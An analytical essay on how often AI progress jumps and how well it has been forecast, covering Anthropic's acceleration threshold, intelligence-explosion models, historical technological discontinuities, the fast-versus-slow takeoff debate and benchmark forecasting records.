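The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. One way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup.

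"Otherwise" is a demanding standard here. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy compares the new pace both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it had made without such help. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to cross the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

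Anthropic changed its own position within two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had to be told about the risks. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to recognise one in time, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
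| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says the model has not met the threshold but calls this assessment uncertain. The assessment covers only that model, so it is consistent with the prospectus, which describes the progress the company expects.

Anthropic has a good reason to rely on expectations, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But the decision depends on a forecast, and the forecasts METR saw are redacted. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis, which was still pending on 12 November.

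### When the feedback loop sustains itself

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better systems can help even more. Each improvement adds research capacity, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Whether this feedback loop keeps speeding up progress depends on which effect is stronger.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from a standard equation for this contest, which Chan and colleagues had applied to AI research:

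growth rate of A = c·A^(λ − β)

A is the quality of AI software, and c is a constant. The equation assumes that AI does all the research, so research labour grows in proportion to A. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose A initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. The table shows how long each successive doubling would take.

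| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | 5.2 months | 6.8 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| +0.39 | 3.9 months | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The +0.39 figure comes from Chan and colleagues' central estimates. With it, each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 17 months in total. Chan and colleagues regard this as the point where the model stops describing reality, not as a prediction. Li and colleagues use the same number only as an illustration. They also show that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents the equation from reaching infinity at a finite date, though growth can still become faster than exponential.

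Anthropic's situation in 2026 was different, because people still did much of the research. Tadepalli (2026) models this intermediate stage in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to find when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. Such acceleration is called a software-driven intelligence explosion.

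Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks complement one another, so abundant work on one cannot fully replace missing work on another. For example, if AI can write code but not choose experiments, a huge supply of code will eventually be of little use.

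The table applies Tadepalli's formula to invented cases. The columns give the amount of work AI can supply relative to the work of the human researchers. The entries give the resulting research capacity, where 1 is the capacity of the researchers alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI work equal to the researchers' | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
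| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | about 370 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing its work from 10 to 100 times that of the researchers adds little, because the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If AI does only as much work as the researchers, raising the share of tasks it can do from 50% to 90% adds nothing, because the same amount of work is spread over more tasks. Large gains require AI to do more work and to be capable of a larger share of the tasks.

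An explosion therefore has two conditions:

λη / β > 1

λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here λ and β have the same roles as before, though Tadepalli measures technology on a different scale. The exponent η measures how quickly better technology raises efficiency, μ how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ how easily one task can substitute for another. Each ratio measures a return. The first condition holds if doubling total past research more than doubles the supply of AI work. The second holds if doubling total past research more than doubles the limit that human-only tasks place on research.

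Tadepalli took estimates of efficiency from earlier studies and derived capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumed that tasks become rarer with length according to a power law, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the share of tasks beyond AI's reach by the same proportion.

| | Best estimate of the return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
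| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Capability seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency is almost exactly at the critical value. When Tadepalli ran simulations with all the uncertain quantities drawn at random, an explosion occurred in 49% of them. This figure describes the model's behavior and is very sensitive to the rate of progress in efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

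Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 24% for everything else combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues and Whitfill disputed the same rate when they examined the 22,000-fold estimate. Because the rate of past progress is still unsettled, it is much harder to predict what AI-assisted research will do next.

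The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. If either slows research, the chance of an explosion is lower than in the simulations. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

Another 2026 paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on directly measuring how strongly each responds, rather than deriving this from a model of individual tasks. This approach requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical data.

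Anthropic's measured acceleration does not show that either condition holds. A useful assistant can raise the pace of research once, even if the returns are too low for the loop to sustain itself. The conditions also assume fixed hardware, while Anthropic's has been growing. A twofold rise measured over one year cannot show whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra warns that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

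### How soon an acceleration could be recognised

Li and colleagues ask how long it would take to distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. Under steady growth, they arrive at a constant average rate and each multiplies capability by the same factor, whereas under acceleration each improvement raises the rate at which the next ones arrive.

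An observer watches the first n improvements and then has to choose between these two explanations. For small improvements, the number needed is about

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is the rise in the natural logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement, and z depends on the chance of error the observer accepts. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, z is 1.645. Because of the two-thirds power, detecting an effect one-eighth the size takes only four times as many observations.

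The next table applies this to the accelerating case above, in which the model reaches infinity after about 17 months on average.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | 6.6 months |
| 10% | about 29 | 11 months |

If progress comes in steps of 10%, the observer would need about two-thirds of the available time to detect an acceleration. Many small steps are easier to judge than a few large ones because luck in the timing of any one step matters less.

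Knowing that an acceleration was under way would not be enough to predict exactly when it would end. Even with every parameter of the model known, the uncertainty is proportional to the time left. With steps of 10%, the standard deviation is about 14% of that time, which is more than two months when 17 months remain and about four days when one month remains. If the amount by which λ exceeds β is also uncertain, very slow explosions become possible, and the average wait becomes infinite even though the explosion is certain to come.

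The observer in the model works under favourable conditions, seeing every improvement on the day it happens, knowing the earlier rate exactly and having only two explanations to consider. Real improvements are much harder to count. Li and colleagues point to the 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Three of them were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff, but running time does not measure how much useful research the agents did.

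METR's evidence that progress sped up at Anthropic came from a few unreleased models and an index with wide margins of error, and the earlier rate it used for comparison may have been unusually low. Its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up excludes steady progress (a value of 1), but other ways of analysing the data give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which nearly includes it.

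## The cases compared, and how often such jumps come

Four of the five episodes are old enough to compare, while AI-assisted research is the least settled. The jump sizes in the table come from different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Transformer, 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | Reasoning models, 2024 | AI-assisted research, 2026 (disputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was new | Dropout; training on GPUs at this scale | Attention without recurrence | About 300 times GPT-2's compute | Reinforcement learning on long solutions, at scale | AI help with much of the research |
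| What was old | Convolutional networks, backpropagation | Attention, dropout, shortcuts between layers | GPT-2's design, examples in the prompt | Chains of thought, training by reward | Not disclosed |
| Size and measure | 3 to 6 years, ImageNet error | 3 to 4 years, compute needed for a given performance | About 6 months, model size; loss near its trend | 5 to 9 months, ECI | About 5 months, Anthropic's AECI |
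| Level or pace | Both | Both, because the advantage grows with compute | Level of spending; neither in loss | Both; the pace roughly doubled | Perhaps both; pace about 1.9 times the old one |
| Time to recognition | About a year | One to three years | Larger rivals followed in 2021 | Months for the method, over a year for the change of pace | Seven months from Mythos Preview to METR's estimate |
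| Who foresaw it | The ingredients were public, but past contest results gave no hint | Several groups were trying to remove recurrence | OpenAI researchers foresaw the loss and the direction, but not the new skills | Theorem-proving programs were a precedent; the size was unknown | Anthropic had a threshold for it but told investors it had missed the start |

### Old ideas and enough compute

In every episode whose method is public, most of the ideas were already familiar. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by the time fast enough processors and enough labelled photographs were available. Attention was three years old when the transformer dropped recurrence, and chain-of-thought prompting was two years old when OpenAI announced o1. The shorter gaps may mean that researchers now try promising ideas at scale sooner. But the length of a gap depends on which earlier idea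 we count from, and reinforcement learning, which o1 also uses, is decades older than o1.

Small experiments also tended to hide the gains. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. On LAMBADA, examples in the prompt made the smallest GPT-3 model worse and the largest one better. Reinforcement learning achieves little if a model solves only one problem in a thousand, and a lot if it solves one in six. In each case, a researcher with a small budget could have tried the right idea and reasonably given up on it.

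The causes differ more. GPT-3 resulted largely from a decision to spend more on a known design, and any company with the money and the scaling law could have made the same decision. The transformer was a design that rival groups were still looking for.

How quickly researchers recognized a jump has had little to do with its size. AlexNet and the transformer each advanced their field by a few years, but image researchers switched to deep learning sooner than language researchers switched to the transformer. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots contest results in which the first deep-learning entries are far above the apparent ceiling of the older techniques. The transformer's early gains in translation were much easier to overlook.

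Older technologies show some similar patterns. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four from several years of research at AI Impacts:

- The first version of a technology is usually almost useless. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message as long as a couple of tweets, and it failed after three weeks.
- Progress then speeds up. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945 and about every six months after the invention of the laser in 1960.
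- Smaller advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts disagree about what will work until someone does it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

The second and fourth patterns fit deep learning fairly well. The first pattern fits GPT-2, which answered only 4% of Natural Questions correctly from a prompt, but not AlexNet or o1, which beat their rivals immediately. It would fit AlexNet if we counted the digit reader of 1990 as the first version, but by that standard it would fit almost any history. A critic in the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* makes this point about the steam engine, whose starting date can vary by millennia depending on which device counts as the first. Korzekwa gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong.

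### AI Impacts' survey of technological trends

This comparison measures jumps in years of progress, as AI Impacts did for records of ship sizes, building heights, explosives, book prices and much else. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 37 trends (38 in the final statistics). Ten events each contributed more than a century of progress at the earlier rate and broke clearly with the trend. The sizes in the table come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

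| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
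| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War | Altitude | 227 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of the longest span | over 100 |

Another five events were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years, including a 19-year jump in airspeed with the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956. Forty-eight more were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for that to mean much.

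Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. These jumps were rare, averaging about 0.001 per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years, but they supplied on average 14% of a trend's total progress. These figures are compatible because many records include long periods in which little happened, followed by one event that changed a lot.

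None of the five AI episodes would be on either of the two lists of clear jumps, because even AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of its trend on all three scales that AI Impacts tried. The other AI record in the survey, the playing strength of chess programs, was so smooth that Grace calls a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching".

A fast-moving field can hardly jump ahead by a century of progress. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a century of progress contains 150 halvings, so a jump of that size would have to cut the compute by a factor of about 10⁴⁵. Even a ten-year jump would take 15 halvings, or a 33,000-fold reduction. But the records for longest bridge and tallest building may rise so slowly that one ambitious project puts them a century ahead. The survey's rate for large jumps is therefore weak evidence of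 how often AI will jump by a few months or years.

### Why the rates are a loose upper bound

The researchers chose trends in which they suspected a jump. They also asked the public for suggestions and, according to Discover, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples of abrupt progress. A random set of trends would therefore probably contain a smaller share of jumps.

Overlapping records add to the problem. Four of the ten largest events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, and one invention can set records on more than one of those measures.

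The team may also have undercounted jumps, because it examined only certain trends over short periods. Grace found many jumps where the team was not particularly looking, and by the end of the project she thought they were more common than she had before. This weakens the upper bound but does not remove it, because the team still found its trends by searching for abrupt progress.

The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One buyer with enough money can order a huge ship even if it has little use. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. GPT-3 also stood out in size while its text-prediction loss stayed close to the trend, though people found far more uses for it than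 for the ship.

Ship size also shows that the measured size of a jump depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but naval ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards a fixed date. Against that curve, the jump was only 11 or 13 years. The hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

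### What marked the clear jumps

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about 1,100 years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled less than twice. The first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings at once. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 550 years, that is about 6,000 years of progress. This is the estimate in Grace (2015), and the later survey raised it to 7,000.

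Grace lists four features that might explain the size of this jump:

- Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction.
- The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.
- By the time anyone understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build.
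- A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so a bomb with slightly too little does not work slightly less well.

But the jump was in power per unit of weight. By cost, nuclear weapons were not clearly better than ordinary explosives at first.

Thresholds can produce jumps without any new physics. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it couldn't fly nearly that far, and aircraft kept getting faster. The first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

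For example, suppose an old method scores 20 and gains 1 point a year, while a new one scores 14 and gains 4. If both can compete from the start, the new method catches up after two years, and the record then rises faster but doesn't jump. But if some other requirement keeps the new method out until year 5, the record goes from 24 to 34 in one year, even though neither method improved abruptly. At the old method's rate, that is ten years of progress in one year, or a jump of nine years.

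Reasoning models may partly fit this pattern. Pretrained models improved for years before they solved enough hard problems for reinforcement learning to work, and someone who measured only finished products would have missed most of that improvement. A careful observer could have predicted the jump in aircraft and missiles by tracking the speed and range of machines that could not yet cross the ocean.

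Jumps also tend to accompany changes of pace. In the survey, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of pace, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but around the time of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year. AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models seem to fit this pattern. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking, and it has exceptions. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

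### Continuous or abrupt progress

The survey is relevant to a long-running dispute about how AI will reach and pass human abilities. Some researchers expect a "slow takeoff", in which weaker systems transform the world first. Others expect a "fast takeoff", in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest. Either would be a much larger change than any of the five episodes so far, so those episodes are only indirect evidence.

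Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a slow takeoff, which he defines in *Arguments about fast takeoff* as the economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. If many people want the thing, someone will make the worse version first, and the next step up will be small. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception he finds. He is not certain of the conclusion, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports him saying that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

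In Overcoming Bias' *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, the economist Robin Hanson points to a large literature which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small contributions. If AI is like other fields, one team is unlikely to find a single idea that puts it far ahead. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that he thinks citations show no academic field advancing mainly through a few large steps. He accepts that bigger innovations occasionally occur.

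Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before deep learning took off, expects abrupt change. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* presents one of his central arguments, which starts from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and diverged fairly recently by evolutionary standards, but only humans build cities and spacecraft. Intelligence may therefore have some "secret sauce", and whoever finds it could advance very quickly.

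AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) finds the argument from human evolution unconvincing. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so the abilities that make humans powerful may have been a side effect. If evolution had selected for engineering, chimpanzee-sized brains might have been capable of a fair amount of it. Human success may also come more from language and shared knowledge than from cleverer individuals. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful abilities, and they can sell a system somewhat worse than the best.

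The first nuclear reactor gives Yudkowsky a better reply to Christiano. An hour before the reaction could sustain itself, the physicists already had a slightly worse version of the reactor, as Christiano's argument requires, but it was of little use. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a system just short of a major advance is almost as valuable as the advance itself.

So far, AI systems just below the best have usually been valuable. Companies sell models with a slightly higher loss, and rivals have often caught up quickly, as DeepSeek did when it published a reasoning model four months after o1-preview. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell gradually and training data improved steadily, which also supports Christiano's view. But a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gives reinforcement learning very few successes to learn from, and a program that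 needs ten correct steps is useless if one is wrong. These cases resemble the reactor more closely, although nobody stayed years ahead because of them.

The dispute often combines two claims, that a few insights contribute most of the progress and that performance leaps when someone finds them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change from the LSTM to the transformer accounted for 72% of the doublings in efficiency that they could reconstruct. Even allowing for the large uncertainty in the estimate, that is hard to reconcile with Hanson's picture of many small contributions. But the gain came gradually as companies trained larger models, much as Christiano would expect. On this evidence, Yudkowsky seems more right about where progress comes from than about how suddenly it arrives.

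AI-assisted research tests another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that AI will speed up its own improvement. In 2018, AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate the world, but said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models showed very fast growth. Tadepalli's model now produces an explosion in about half of its simulations, which makes the 2018 reply less reassuring. METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at one company is compatible with either view, because a slow takeoff would also include a period in which AI speeds up research. Nobody has yet shown that the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

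History alone may never settle the dispute, because almost any event looks gradual at a fine enough scale. The critic in the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* imagines an economist who survives a sudden takeoff, plots each short-lived intermediate system and finds a smooth curve. Christiano's definition avoids this problem by fixing the measure and the time units in advance, but we can't use it to decide who is right until the economy starts growing much faster. The two men also bet on AI and the mathematics olympiad, but the outcome tests short-range forecasts more than the shape of a takeoff.

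### A random-arrival estimate

The survey's jumps are too large to give a useful rate for AI, but AI's own record can give a rough one. Leaving out 2026 as disputed, there were four episodes in the fourteen years from 2012 to 2026. Suppose that they arrive at random, with the same chance in every month regardless of when the last one came. The chance of at least one more within t years is then

P = 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ

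where r is the average number of episodes a year. With r = 4/14, or about 0.29, and t = 3, rt is 0.86 and P is 58%.

Four episodes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90% interval for the true average runs from 1.4 to 9.2 episodes in fourteen years. With an average of 1.4, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing four or more episodes, and with an average of 9.2, about a 5% chance of seeing four or fewer.

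| | Average number in 14 years | Average gap | Chance within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1.4 | 10 years | 9% | 25% | 39% |
| Central estimate | 4 | 3.5 years | 25% | 58% | 76% |
| High end | 9.2 | 1.5 years | 48% | 86% | 96% |

Based on this record alone, the chance of another episode within three years can only be narrowed to between 25% and 86%. That range accounts for random variation in the number of episodes, but not for errors in how people chose and dated them in hindsight.

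The starting date is a problem. The period begins in 2012 because AlexNet appeared then, so it was certain to contain at least one episode. The next table shows how the central estimate changes with other defensible choices.

| What we count | Episodes | Years | Chance of another within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four since 2012 | 4 | 14 | 58% |
| The same, without AlexNet because it sets the starting date | 3 | 14 | 47% |
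| Only AlexNet and the transformer, the two largest | 2 | 14 | 35% |
| All four, plus AI-assisted research in 2026 | 5 | 14 | 66% |
| The same four, counting from the digit readers of 1990 | 4 | 36 | 28% |

The last row is right only if nothing between 1990 and 2012 belongs on the list, which is doubtful because the LSTM dates from 1997. The count could also be missing an episode from 2025 or 2026, since it took more than a year to establish that progress had sped up in 2024.

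The assumption that jumps arrive at random is also shaky. The gaps between the four episodes were five, three and four years. If we split twelve years into three gaps at random, all three will be at least three years long only about 6% of the time. The episodes may be more regular than chance would produce, perhaps because each new method takes a few years to exploit. A more mundane explanation is that people who list such episodes tend to merge advances that come close together. Three gaps are too few to conclude that the next episode is due in 2028.

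The rate may also have changed. AI now has far more researchers, money and compute than in 2012, which could make advances more frequent, but the easiest ideas may already be gone. AI Impacts' wider survey gives little support for a steady rise in frequency. Most of its jumps came after 1800, but Grace saw no obvious increase in their frequency since then, and seven of the nine clear ones since 1900 happened by 1960.

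Even if the 58% estimate is well founded, it covers very different events. It is the chance of an advance that people would later list alongside GPT-3, whose loss stayed near its trend, and AlexNet, which was three to six years ahead of trend. The central estimate for another advance on the scale of AlexNet or the transformer is 35% within three years. Its 90% interval is wide, from 7% to 74%, because it is based on only two past cases.

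## How forecasts have fared

A base rate gives the chance of another jump, but not its date, size or cause. Many people have made more specific forecasts about AI, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the predictions with the results.

### The contest that began in 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people competed for modest prizes by predicting the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The table compares their combined forecasts for 2022 with the results.

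| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. On the altered images, progress was slower than they expected.

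The MATH result depended on the exact deadline. The record was 6.9% when the contest began and was still about 7% the day before the forecasts came due. On the due date, 30 June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The forecasters expected MATH scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva was almost three years ahead of their forecast. They also underestimated the longer trend. The record at the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

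Small prizes may have limited forecasters' effort, and Hypermind's software restricted how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score without that restriction. Four years before that date, Minerva's result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. But Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had warned that 72.5% was too low, because he thought just combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

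It is unclear how much of the improvement came from skill. Steinhardt and Metaculus made their forecasts just after a jump, when the new level was known, and no comparable jump came in the next twelve months. Two good results are also too few to show that a forecaster is reliable.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects being forecast, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

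| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

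Across all 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. This is limited support for extending trends in AI, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. On MATH, the trend up to June 2022 was nearly flat, and extending it would not have predicted Minerva's score.

The institute now surveys a standing panel. In late 2025, it asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

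The forecast for the score was wrong, but the test had only 15 problems, so the apparent jump of five years' progress is poor evidence of how much ability had improved. A reader points out in a comment on the institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. With five successes in 15, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%.

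The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That estimate nearly reached the experts' figure with more than seven months of the year left, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

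The experts' forecast implies one doubling every 216 days, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings and about 255 days were left in the year. METR's original estimate for the 50% horizon was 207 days. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, their forecast matched the old trend, although METR had already found faster progress since 2023.

Their longer forecast was far more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That is only about 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so the two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to more than two years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

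Forecasts of AI progress are not always too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close to the benchmark results. The main exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems.

Nobody can check forecasts of more distant milestones yet, but how much they change is a reason for caution. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, reports this change and concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well its methods work.

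### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's 2025 trend had the time horizon doubling every 207 days. At that rate, it would have grown from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to about five hours in February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month.

Part of the difference comes from a new set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper even though the models were the same. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the abilities of future models well and still missed the published number.

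The estimates also became less precise as models solved more of the longest tasks. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is just wide enough to include the old trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that modelling assumptions matter more as the tasks become too easy for the models.

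Even forecasts made with much newer data fell behind. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the 50% horizon already seemed clearly too low.

### Successive S-curves

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and expect growth to level off too soon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and estimated that yearly gains in minutes had begun to shrink after 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point.

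They also proposed a model with two S-curves. One represents the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks, and the other represents reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, and b and r are S-curves that rise from near 0 to 1. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The two parts multiply because reasoning training helps little without a good base model but can greatly increase the value of a good one.

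The table gives an invented example. The base curve has a ceiling of 10 and an inflection point in year 4. Reasoning arrives after year 4, and its curve has an inflection point in year 8.

| Year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.2 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Multiplier from reasoning | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 16 | 27 | 30 |
| Horizon | 1.2 | 5.0 | 40 | 157 | 274 | 304 |
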